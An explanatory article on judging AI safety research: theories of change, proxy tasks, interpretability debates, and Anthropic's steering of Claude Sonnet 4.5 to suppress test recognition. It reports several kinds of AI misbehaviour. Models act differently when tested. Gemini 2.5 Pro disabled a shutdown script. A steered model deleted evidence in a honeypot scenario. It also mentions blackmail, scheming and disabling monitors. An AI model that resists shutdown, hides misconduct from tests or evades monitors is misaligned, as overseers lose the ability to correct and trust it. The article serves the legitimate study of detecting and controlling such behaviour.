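# How AI safety research projects are evaluated: theories of change, proxy goals and project value

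## Why the value of a safety project is hard to observe

AI safety research aims to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. Some researchers study how models work internally, some test them for deception or dangerous skills, and others try to train them to behave as their developers intend. They work at universities, non-profits, and AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the work is done in projects, in which a few people spend some months on a question.

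Suppose a safety research team has spent six months on a project and produced a paper, some code, and a method that detects lies in a current chatbot better than earlier methods did. A funder, a manager, or the team itself, which has to choose its next project, must now judge whether the work was worth doing.

Citations, users, grants and benchmark scores can all be counted, but none of them shows whether the world is safer. Citations show that other researchers found the paper worth mentioning, and users show that the tool does something people want. A new grant shows that a funder found the plan convincing. A benchmark score shows how well the method did on a standard set of test problems.

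In most applied fields, researchers can eventually check such signals against the outcome itself. A drug trial, for example, compares deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among those who did not. Safety researchers mostly can't make this kind of check, partly because their gravest concerns are about systems more capable than today's. The lie detector works on a current chatbot, but the team has not yet tested it on the kind of model that worried them.

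Even when that model arrives, it will be hard to tell whether the detector has succeeded. Suppose a company runs the detector on the model for a year, with no alarms and no disasters. The model may never have deceived anyone. It may have deceived people without the detector catching it, and the harm has not surfaced yet. Or the company may have prevented a disaster by training the model more carefully, because it knew the model would have to pass the detector. The year's records would look the same in all three cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the detector.

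Benchmark scores in AI safety are less reliable than they seem because a model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem peculiar to this field. Neel Nanda gives an example from Anthropic in his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic ran its misalignment tests, which check whether a model acts against its developers' intentions, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model scored 0% misaligned. That score could mean the problem was solved, but it could also reflect the model's ability to detect tests, which was far better than that of earlier models.

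A safety project can be a *hidden failure*, meaning that it does no good and the people who ran it never find out. An open failure is less of a problem, because the team sees that nobody uses the tool or that the result does not replicate, and moves on. We can think of a project's effect as how widely people use the work multiplied by how much good each use does. Citations, users and grants are evidence of how widely the work is used. If each use does no good, the project has no effect however many companies install the tool. The effect can even be negative, for example if a company trusts a weak detector and drops a better safeguard. An ordinary business is partly protected by customers who notice when its product does not work, but the customers of a safety tool are often no better able to notice than its makers.

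### True, important, worth the effort

People judging a project tend to treat three questions as one: whether the finding is true, whether it matters, and whether the project was a good use of effort given what the team knew at the start.

The most familiar difficulty is determining whether a project's findings are true. For example, a lie detector might respond to lies, or only to a quirk of wording that the lies in the test set happen to share. Researchers use controls, replications and comparisons against simpler methods to find out which, though these may not settle the question completely.

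Replicating a finding doesn't make it useful. A team could establish beyond doubt how a small, obsolete model chooses between "a" and "an" without reducing any risk. As Nanda puts it, "even if your insights are true, they're not necessarily useful". A safety project's usefulness depends on a link between its finding and some future system, and nobody can yet observe that link.

A project's value depends on its odds of success, its costs and the alternatives at the time of the decision. A project may therefore have been the best bet available even if it found nothing, or a poor bet that happened to produce an impressive result. A funder who judges value by results, because those are what can be seen after six months, will punish teams for trying hard problems and reward them for choosing safe, trivial ones.

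A team that wasted six months on a project can still say it was a good bet at the time, and for a single project that claim is hard to refute. It is more credible if the team wrote down beforehand what it expected to find, how likely it thought success was, and what would have made it stop.

### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

Philosophers of science call this last kind of judgement one of *pursuit-worthiness*, meaning whether an idea deserves further work, as distinct from whether the evidence supports it well enough to believe. Larry Laudan set out the distinction in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. Laudan (1981) defended it against critics in *The Philosophy of Progress*, using the case of the early Copernicans. He argued that sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on the theory that the earth goes round the sun, but not yet to accept it, because the evidence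 and arguments of the day favoured its rivals. He said much the same of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, arguing that it was irrational to accept it in the 1930s even though scientists now accept a rather similar theory.

Laudan argues that later success does not justify early belief, because what it is rational to accept depends on the evidence available at the time. By the same reasoning, later failure does not show that early work was unreasonable. He admitted that his distinction between developing an idea and believing it might look like having it both ways, and replied that this was its purpose. It allows scientists to develop an unproven idea without lowering the standard for belief.

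The distinction also explains some disagreements. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues that "theory choice" is ambiguous in several ways, including whether it refers to a theory's success or to whether the theory is worth pursuing. Two safety researchers who disagree about a method may both be right, because one is asking how well it has worked so far and the other is asking whether to spend next year on it.

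What makes an idea worth pursuing is harder to say. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) reports, and then criticises, Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals. The rate of progress is the tradition's effectiveness at solving problems over time. This criterion transfers badly to AI safety. Laudan credits a theory only with solving problems that concern situations people have already observed, which sensibly stops theorists from claiming credit for solving imaginary problems. But nobody has fully observed the problems that safety researchers most want to solve. A line of research could progress quickly by Laudan's measure, on the problems of today's models, and contribute nothing to solving those of later ones.

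*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) offers a looser account that works better here. It takes up an idea of the American philosopher Charles Peirce and treats the choice of what to pursue as an investment under uncertainty, in which one weighs the expected gain in knowledge against the resources the project is likely to need. The expected gain is the sum of *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over all possible results, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the project reaches result *i* and *v*ᵢ is the value of that result.

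Suppose project A has a one in ten chance of a result worth 100 units and otherwise yields nothing, while project B is certain to yield 5 units at the same cost. A is the better choice because its expected gain is 10 and B's is 5, but a team that chooses A has a nine in ten chance of producing nothing. Real projects do not come with such figures, and Duerr and Fischer expect that weighing them will require informed judgement and seldom reduce to a calculation. They also note that two rival ideas can both deserve pursuit, so a funder can back one safety approach without judging its competitor false.

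The best case, on their account, is a project that teaches something whatever the result. Their example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Safety projects often lack this property. If researchers search a model for a hidden goal and find none, the model may not have one, or their method may be too weak to find it.

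A project's gain also depends on who pursues it and what goals it is meant to serve. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer) reduces the various notions of pursuit-worthiness to one pattern with three variables: who is pursuing, what they pursue, and which goals the pursuit should serve. It separates purely epistemic goals, such as explanation, from practical ones. A physicist can often defend a project by what it taught, but a safety team whose stated goal is lower risk must also explain how what it learned could help prevent harm. A project's value can also vary with the team, since a project that makes sense for a team with access to an AI company's newest models may make none for a university group without it.

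### Interpretability and its tools

Much of the recent argument over how to judge safety projects has taken place in *interpretability* research, which tries to understand or explain why models behave as they do. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. These intermediate numbers, which researchers call *activations*, are the model's *internal activity*. *Mechanistic interpretability* uses what is inside the model to work out how it produces its behaviour, and is the subject of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

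The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a concept. They might record the activity while the model reads a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then fit a rule that separates the two sets. The rule may detect falsehood in new text, or it may only detect an accidental pattern in the wording of the training statements.

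A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activation space that researchers add to or subtract from the model's activations to change its behaviour, whereas a probe only reads the activations. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used one on the test-aware Sonnet 4.5. As Nanda explains it, they took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted it while the model worked so that the model would stop treating the evaluation as an evaluation.

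Both tools require the researcher to name the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that many of these components will match something a person can recognise, including things nobody thought to look for.

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known property, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice play a similar role. Because the researchers know the goal is there, if a method fails to find it, they can blame the method. Many other negative results are ambiguous because there may have been nothing to find.

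### A proposal from Google DeepMind

Laudan, arguing against the view that science aims at truth, wrote that it is irrational to adopt a goal if we do not know how to achieve it, could not recognise that we had achieved it, and cannot tell whether we are getting closer to it. The goal of preventing an AI catastrophe comes close to having all three problems. Laudan's standard is surely too strict for practical life, since people work to prevent nuclear war under similar conditions and nobody thinks them irrational. But the third problem still matters, because a team that cannot tell whether it is getting closer to its goal cannot correct its course.

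In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda runs, proposed a way to deal with this difficulty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) divides the case for a project into three levels. The *theory of change* is the argument for how the work could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. The *North Star* is an intermediate goal that would bring that outcome closer. The *proxy task* is an objective task on today's models whose result should track progress toward the North Star. In the paper's example, the team wants to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are, so it aims to stop models from acting differently when they are tested. Its proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that already shows it.

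The post appeared when it did for two reasons. The first was the team's disappointment with its attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tracking measures that it later concluded had taught it little. Nanda had already given up hope of full reverse-engineering when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025. The second reason was that newer models and better techniques for building model organisms gave the team far more real cases to test its ideas on. Researchers had discussed test-aware behaviour for years but, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, had seen almost none of it before 2025. Now they had Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time after Anthropic's researchers subtracted the steering vector.

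## Theories of change: the argument from a project to lower risk

A *theory of change* is a step-by-step causal argument that a project's output will lead to the outcome its researchers want. For the team with the lie detector, the output is a method and some code, and the outcome is a lower chance that a deceptive AI system does serious harm. For the first to lead to the second, somebody has to run the detector on a model that might deceive, the detector has to catch the deception, and the people who see the alarm have to do something they would not otherwise have done. Writers on interpretability often call this a *theory of impact*.

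The term comes from programme evaluation, the branch of social research that studies whether public programmes work. Evaluators had long drawn *logic models*, charts that set out a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes in order. A chart for a job-training scheme might run from funding to classes to graduates to employment. In 1995 the American evaluation researcher Carol Weiss argued for theories of change in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, an essay on community programmes for children and families. Such programmes do many things at once and can take years to show results. Weiss wanted evaluators to write out the assumptions that connect each step to the next, and test them. In the job-training scheme, they could check whether graduates had learnt the skill, and whether local employers wanted it, long before they could measure employment. An AI safety team is in a similar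 position, except that it may never be able to measure the final outcome.

Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, divides a theory of change into a goal, the intermediate outcomes it requires, the project's outputs, and the assumptions behind each step. Its central question is who has to act differently. In one example, a student chooses mechanistic interpretability for a thesis and gives only the importance of AI safety as the reason. This explains why the student cares, but not what the thesis might find or who would use it. In the improved version, the student instead compares safety protocols for deploying AI models, and works with a company that might adopt them. Once a student has to name somebody who will act on the thesis, a different topic may look better.

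A theory of change also differs from a research agenda, which lists questions worth answering and can be good even if nobody has worked out who needs the answers. A project plan sets out who will do what by when, and it ends with the paper or tool, where the theory of change begins. An overall strategy for making advanced AI safe must explain how training, monitoring, regulation and other measures together lead to a good outcome, while a project's theory of change only has to explain that project's contribution.

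### Putting numbers on the links

Take the lie detector again and put a probability on each link. The numbers are invented. The chance that the method works, in the sense that it detects lies and not a quirk of the test set, is 0.4. If it works, the chance that it transfers to the future models that worry the team is 0.3. If it transfers, the chance that a developer adopts it is 0.5. And if a developer adopts it, the chance that its use changes a decision that matters, such as whether to release a model, is 0.2. The chance that all of this happens is

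0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.012,

or a little over one in a hundred. That isn't a reason to drop the project, since a 1.2% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe could be worth far more than six months of a few people's time. But it is lower than most readers would guess from the separate links, none of which looks hopeless.

Now suppose the team tries the detector on a series of larger models and it still works, so they raise their estimate for transfer from 0.3 to 0.5. The product rises to 0.02. Laboratory results like this one help the team judge whether the method works and whether it transfers. The team learns very little from them about whether an alarm would change anyone's mind, or about adoption, which depends on what the developer already uses and who inside the company wants the tool. Even if experiments raised both laboratory links to 1, the product would be only 0.5 × 0.2 =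 0.1. With the original numbers, an agreement that made adoption certain would raise the product to 0.024, more than the 0.02 reached after the transfer experiments.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact. They propose judging it by its *actionability*, the extent to which its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. This test requires evidence about the later links in the chain from a project to lower risk.

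Each probability in the multiplication has to be the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, but it's easy to use a general figure instead. Developers test methods before adopting them, so they are more likely to adopt one that works and transfers than an average one. If the right figure for adoption is 0.8, the product is about 0.019. Success at one step can also lower the chance of a later one. The developers most willing to install a lie detector are probably the careful ones, who would have handled a deceptive model sensibly anyway. If that cuts the chance of changing a decision from 0.2 to 0.05, the original product falls to 0.003.

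A single chain also leaves out other routes to impact. Even if the detector never guards a real model, other researchers could learn from it how models represent falsehood, or it could give regulators something to require. If another, independent route had a 0.01 chance of success, the chance that at least one of the two succeeded would be 1 − (0.988 × 0.99), or about 0.022. But routes are seldom independent. If the detector only picks up a quirk of wording, the lesson about falsehood is wrong too, and requiring the detector does no good.

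### Nineteen routes for interpretability

Interpretability is a good test of theories of change because its practitioners have proposed so many. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for how the field could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Many of the arguments for interpretability research involve inspecting models. A developer could examine a finished model and release it only if it seemed safe, look for signs of deception, or check the model during training and stop a run that was going wrong. Developers could also use interpretability to change the training, for example by rewarding a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons, or by building an interpretability tool into the training objective. Other arguments are about knowledge. Researchers who can see why a model gave a bad answer can fix the problem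 sooner, and may be better at predicting how later systems will behave. Many other arguments depend on how people react. Rival developers who can inspect each other's systems may trust each other more, regulators may write stricter rules if auditors have tools to check compliance, and a clear example of a deceptive model might persuade the field to slow down. A more unusual proposal is "microscope AI", in which developers train a capable system, never deploy it, and examine its internals to find out what it has learnt.

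Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments. The group rated speeding up other alignment research highest, auditing for deception second, and trust between developers lowest. He warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated routes. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on the list that it "does not have a great story for wins". If the audit finds nothing wrong, the developer would have been fine without it. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds the model back, but a less careful company builds the same thing. For the audit to help, people must have been unsure about the risk, the evidence must convince most of them, and the extra time must make a difference. A tool used in training depends on fewer conditions. It helps if the model would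 otherwise have become deceptive and the tool prevents that. Nanda worried that the pressure of training would break the tool.

Shah granted that the probabilities of the links matter as well as their number. A year later he thought he had undersold auditing, because a developer known to audit its models thoroughly frightens its rivals less and gives them less reason to race. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that the results of successive audits are correlated. If a model fails an audit and the developer doesn't understand what went wrong, the next model will probably fail too.

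### The case against the list

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) objects to nearly everything on Nanda's list. He repeatedly argues that other approaches would reach these goals more directly than interpretability, such as governance work to get developers to coordinate and behavioural tests to find out whether a model is dangerous.

Segerie argued that interpretability explains discoveries after the fact and does not predict them. Nanda had cited *induction heads* as an example of prediction. These are components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they appear suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers had noticed the sudden gain in this ability by measuring the model's errors and by having it copy random sequences. In his view, interpretability added only that the gain happened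 when the induction heads appeared.

Segerie thought auditing for deception was out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would offer any way to deal with a deceptive model, and Segerie put the field at level two. He also doubted that danger could be located in any one part of a model. A component that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system, or to one that can recognise a dangerous gun. He argued that interpretability might do harm by helping developers build more capable models or by giving them a false sense of control. He also thought it was using up talent, as 14 of the 16 final projects on a 2023 training programme for safety researchers were on interpretability.

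Hubinger replied that Segerie had quoted his doubts about interpretability but not his view that the alternatives are even harder. Segerie hoped to catch deception by reading the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it reasons. Hubinger answered that a deceptive model need not write its deception down legibly, and that training a model not to write it down might only teach it to hide better. This is a good reply, because calling interpretability "not the most direct way" counts against it only if the more direct way works.

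Shah described interpretability as a bet on new *affordances*, abilities that researchers lack today and could later use to build safety techniques. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, each might be able to challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. He also noted that Segerie's worries, that the work could advance capabilities and that models could learn to fool the tool, apply to any technique for building aligned models. Segerie accepted much of this and said he thought most alignment work was less important than governance, so that part of his case is largely about alignment work in general. Richard Ngo, another commenter, rejected this way of reasoning about new science altogether, because the uses of a breakthrough are very hard to imagine beforehand.

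Segerie has since decided that he was probably wrong about the harm to safety from improved capabilities, and that "out of reach" was a little too strong. His best point does not depend on either claim. He observed that the top-rated route, speeding up other alignment research, is valid only if some of the other routes succeed. Most of the 19 arguments also depend on researchers being able to tell what a large model is doing, so they are far from independent, and most would fail together if researchers never gained that ability.

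How good the ability has to be depends on the route. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, one participant estimated that an explanation capturing less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves you with something no better than GPT-3.5, but warned that the numbers needed checking. The missing 2% could contain everything that makes the newer model more worrying. The best example the other side offered explained 77% of the effect of one component in GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model. That side replied that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation could still capture, but agreed that ruling out a deceptive component altogether would take something like 99.9%. In the invented chain above, "the method works" got a probability of 0.4. That probability would be much lower for an audit that has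 to certify a model as safe.

### Routes that need less understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion and chose theories of change that do not require complete or highly certain explanations. It described them in *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, published in December 2025 alongside *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One is the *science of misalignment*. Suppose a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code. It may have been scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) or just confused. Developers would need to raise an alarm and make a thorough repair if it was scheming, but an ordinary fix would do if it was confused. Interpretability researchers would gather evidence for and against each explanation of this incident, which is much easier than proving that a model is aligned in every situation. The team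 calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It admits that this leaves the harder problem of what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone.

Interpretability can also help where other kinds of safety work are weak. If a model can recognise alignment tests, the obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, but the team expects future models to recognise those too. Subtracting a steering vector, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, has different weaknesses. This is probably the best answer so far to Segerie's complaint about directness, because the direct method here, making tests more realistic, has a known way of failing.

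Another route is *AI control*, which tries to get useful work out of a model that may be misaligned while preventing it from doing anything disastrous, such as disabling its monitors. A monitor has to run all the time, so it must use little compute. Probes meet this requirement because they reuse computation the model has already done. The team acknowledges that researchers can test a control system by letting a model try to subvert it, but have no equally robust way to measure how much an interpretability method inside that system would help.

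The team also hopes to influence training directly, for example by suppressing an unwanted concept inside a model while fine-tuning it. Adoption is the weakest step in this argument, because developers would have to change their standard training systems. The team therefore thinks the method would need to be very successful before anyone used it in production. It would also have to beat the simpler option of getting better training data.

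These routes require less of the method than those on the 2022 list, and researchers can test some of their early links now. The later links are not obviously stronger. If researchers show that a model was scheming, somebody with authority still has to act on the finding, and the team describes such evidence as valuable but not sufficient.

The team also recommends *robustly useful settings*, research settings that look valuable under several theories of change, and does not insist that every project have one confident theory. One example is studying models that reason at length before they answer. Progress there could help researchers explain a suspicious incident, investigate behaviour flagged by a monitor, and clarify what it means for a model to have goals. The researcher should still keep at least one plausible theory of change in mind. Nanda had come to a similar view of his own list.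 In a later comment, he wrote that having a number of routes in mind is better than reasoning backwards from a single fragile one.

### One can be written for almost anything

Nanda wrote his list in one to three hours. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* states a theory of change for many of the research agendas it covers, and its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop session meant to help researchers, many of whom were already excited about the area, work out what they were aiming for and why. If theories of change are this easy to produce, and if people often produce them after choosing the work, then having one is weak evidence that a project is good.

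Theories of change differ greatly in how much they expose to criticism. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the review's website, gives a theory of change in which researchers apply their skills to concrete problems and quickly develop tools with immediate, measurable impact on safety. This covers the steps that researchers control, but leaves unstated the assumption that someone will adopt a tool or make a decision because of it.

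Arb Research's theory of change for the most common approach, which is to keep adjusting models until they behave well, is a long list of assumptions. These include that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, that it will learn broadly human concepts, and that training it to do what we want will also teach it to avoid what we don't want. Sceptics and honest supporters can both use the list to say which assumption is false, and supporters can also identify the one that most needs an experiment.

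A theory of change must also show that the project is better than other ways of reaching the same outcome. Segerie says that listing benefits is not enough, and that the author must explain why they outweigh the possible harms. Almost any project can be connected to lower risk by some chain of events, but far fewer have a chain that names who will act and is better than what the same people could do instead. Even then, the author can estimate the links too generously, so it helps if someone with no stake in the project estimates them.

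Some researchers would accept other evidence in place of the argument. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* wanted a line of research to have either a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful or some grounding in results, such as steady improvement on a useful task. Google DeepMind likewise supports some work on today's models that has no clear theory of change, provided that people outside interpretability use the results. It does this to diversify, in case its present beliefs about AGI are badly wrong. It considers adoption useful feedback only if users are trying to judge whether the tool helps, rather than using it because they like interpretability.

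### A project without a place in a larger strategy

A project can have a good theory of change for its own small contribution without being part of any plan that would make advanced AI safe. One reader raised this concern with Nanda by asking what overall alignment strategy pragmatic interpretability fits into. The reader thought full understanding of a model might let developers find its goal and replace it with a better one, or be certain that it was honestly reporting its beliefs, and that either ability would transform the problem. Pragmatic interpretability seemed to the reader, at best, to strengthen existing strategies.

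Nanda's stated views largely agree with this description. In the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he moved from seeing interpretability as having a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", and called it one useful tool among many. Google DeepMind similarly calls interpretability "not a silver bullet". On this view, the overall strategy is a collection of partial safeguards, and each project tries to strengthen one or add another.

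How well such a collection works depends on whether its safeguards fail on the same models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three safeguards each miss one deceptive model in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same model less than once in a hundred times. If any model that can evade one can evade them all, the three together are no better than one. The team responds that methods based on a model's internals are "decorrelated" from the others, meaning they tend to fail in different circumstances. That is plausible for today's models but much less certain for a model capable enough to work out how its developers are watching it, which is the case the reader had in mind.

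A project can also be justified without settling which strategy is right. Evidence that a particular model schemed would help developers who are trying to repair their models, and also people who think alignment is going badly and want AI development to slow down. Google DeepMind makes this point about its science of misalignment, which therefore has a place in two quite different strategies. A small project can reasonably leave the choice between them to others. But someone who expects both strategies to fail has no reason to value the project for its effect on risk, however well the researchers do their part.

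## North Stars and proxy tasks: intermediate goals and tests on today's models

Even a modest theory of change ends in an outcome that nobody can measure yet, so researchers need a nearer goal, called a North Star. This goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so researchers track progress toward it with a proxy task that they can test on today's models.

One theory of change can have several North Stars. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a team that wants to catch a scheming AI system. The team could aim to identify the hidden goals of powerful future systems. Its proxy task might be to train a model organism with a known goal and test whether researchers who haven't been told the goal can find it. Or the team could aim to detect deception in future systems, and practise on lies that current models tell in ordinary use, such as lies about whether they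 faked a test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has doubts about this second task, because researchers would first have to find natural examples and give good reasons to think they involve deception. The team thinks it would be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until better examples are found.

A North Star usually covers only part of the problem. For example, if developers could stop models from acting differently when tested, they could trust their alignment tests more. But the tests might still be badly designed, and someone would still have to fix a model that failed them.

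Proxy tasks sometimes include restrictions that would be odd in ordinary work. Suppose the North Star is to interpret a model so capable that people can't judge its answers. Reading a current model's answers would give researchers help they won't have later, so they might agree to show the answers only to a weaker model. In a project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. The researchers used data in which every example contained such a cue, and did not allow themselves to change the data. Cleaning the data would be the usual solution, but it would have taught them nothing about cases where cleaning is impossible.

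### How much a success should change your mind

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make researchers believe they had made progress on their North Star. If it wouldn't, the researchers need a different task.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a method helps with the North Star, and let *E* be success on the proxy task. Then

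P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)].

The left side is the odds that the method helps, given the success. The first bracket is the odds before the test. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely success is if the method helps than if it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives its method a 20% chance of helping, or odds of 0.25. The team thinks the method would succeed on the proxy task with probability 0.8 if it helps and 0.4 if it doesn't. Success is twice as likely if the method helps (a likelihood ratio of 2), so it would double the odds to 0.5, a probability of about 33%. Failure is three times as likely if the method doesn't help (0.6 against 0.2), so it would lower the probability to about 8%.

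Now suppose the task is easy enough that the method would succeed with probability 0.99 if it helps and 0.9 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so success raises the probability that the method helps from 20% to about 22%. The team could spend six months getting an excellent score and be almost as unsure as when it began. Failure would still be informative, lowering the probability to about 2%. An easy task can therefore help rule out bad methods with little effort, even though passing it is weak evidence of progress.

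A team can improve a proxy task by making useless methods less likely to succeed at it. The team can add controls, test on fresh data, and ask what kind of useless method would still score well. Optimising hard for the task makes such methods more likely to succeed, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Success on several tasks is stronger evidence than success on one only if the method could have failed them for different reasons. With two independent tasks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, success on both would raise the team's estimate from 20% to 50%. But if both test sets share a quirk of wording, a method that exploits it will pass both, so the second success adds very little evidence.

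### Benchmarks, downstream tasks and applied work

A *benchmark* is a standard set of problems on which many teams compare their methods. Researchers can use one as a proxy task, but only if they can say which North Star a better score would move them toward. They should also be ready to drop it if better scores turn out not to do so, even though a benchmark is useful for comparison partly because everyone keeps using it.

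A proxy task is very close to what the interpretability researcher Sam Marks calls a *downstream task*, a task outside interpretability that researchers can use to check whether their understanding is useful. Google DeepMind's team uses a different name for two reasons. Downstream tasks are good for testing whether an insight is true, but a true insight may be unimportant, so the team pairs each task with a North Star. The word "proxy" also reminds researchers that the task isn't their real goal.

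In applied work, the task is itself the goal. For a company using a probe to block requests for help with weapons on its current chatbot, every extra request the probe catches is a success, whatever later models are like. If the company instead wants to know whether probes could monitor much more capable models, the same result matters only to the extent that it would carry over to them. Nanda denies that his team has switched to applied interpretability, although the team thinks such work teaches researchers a lot about practical problems.

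### A prediction that could fail

A proxy task can test understanding directly. This addresses one worry about proxy tasks, that they reward tricks rather than the understanding interpretability researchers originally wanted. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model does something can predict what will happen when she intervenes, then intervene and check. If her project needs that understanding to reach its North Star, the prediction can serve as the proxy task even if it has no obvious connection with safety.

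Google DeepMind's team did this when it studied *shutdown resistance*. Its researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems on a computer, and told it that the machine would shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow itself to be shut down. After reading its chain of thought, they hypothesised that this behaviour, which looks like a drive for self-preservation, came from two conflicting instructions, and that the model sometimes gave priority to the maths. They predicted that it would comply if they stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown came first, and it always did.

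This is fairly strong evidence, because a model trying to survive would probably still have resisted shutdown some of the time after one clearer instruction. But it covers only one model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team couldn't investigate those cases, because OpenAI does not release those models for outsiders to inspect.

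The team wants such predictions to be about something other than the researchers' own tools. For example, a researcher might report that a sparse autoencoder component seems to represent testing and has some causal effect. The team would be more impressed if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing changed how often the model resorts to blackmail. Readers can check a claim about blackmail without accepting that the components mean what their labels suggest.

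### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of a good proxy task is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report Anthropic published with the model, has the full account.

Sonnet 4.5 often said that a scenario looked like a test, and when it did, it rarely misbehaved. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and how it would behave if it didn't recognise them. They first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. On tests for misalignment, the components whose activity had grown most included some that respond to fake, fictional or machine-generated text and one that responds to discussions of AI safety.

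The researchers then assembled 14 steering vectors. Ten were components of the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one vector at a time while the model worked through 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios designed to elicit bad behavior. In one, the model is a company's assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record.

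Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in over 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none of them. For example, it refused to delete the evidence. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less often, and subtracting some of them also made it misbehave sometimes. The misbehavior rate was 0% or between 1% and 5% for most vectors, and the highest rate was 8–9%. With one vector subtracted, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

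The often-quoted figure of 8% is therefore the top of a range on one set of tests, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it took every situation to be real. On 50 scenarios that tempted the model to sabotage research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On a set about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

Some of the misbehaviour could also be a side effect of the steering, since any hard push on a model's internal activity might make it behave worse. To check this, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen components at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour. This makes the original result much less likely if the vectors have nothing to do with testing, so it raises the likelihood ratio.

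The random vectors do not exclude a subtler explanation, that a vector mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically". Subtracting such a vector would make the model behave worse even if it would never have misbehaved in real use. Anthropic could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because the prompts in its pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team names the same confounder and also doubts that it explains the result. Another reason for caution is that the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when a model misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have slightly damaged the model's reasoning.

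This problem gets worse if researchers choose the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, since that would favour a vector that also suppresses ethics. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar point in describing the approach of Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work. Researchers should tune the steering to suppress recognition of tests, and measure the rate of misbehaviour as a result rather than tune for it. They would still have to decide which vector to use, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone.

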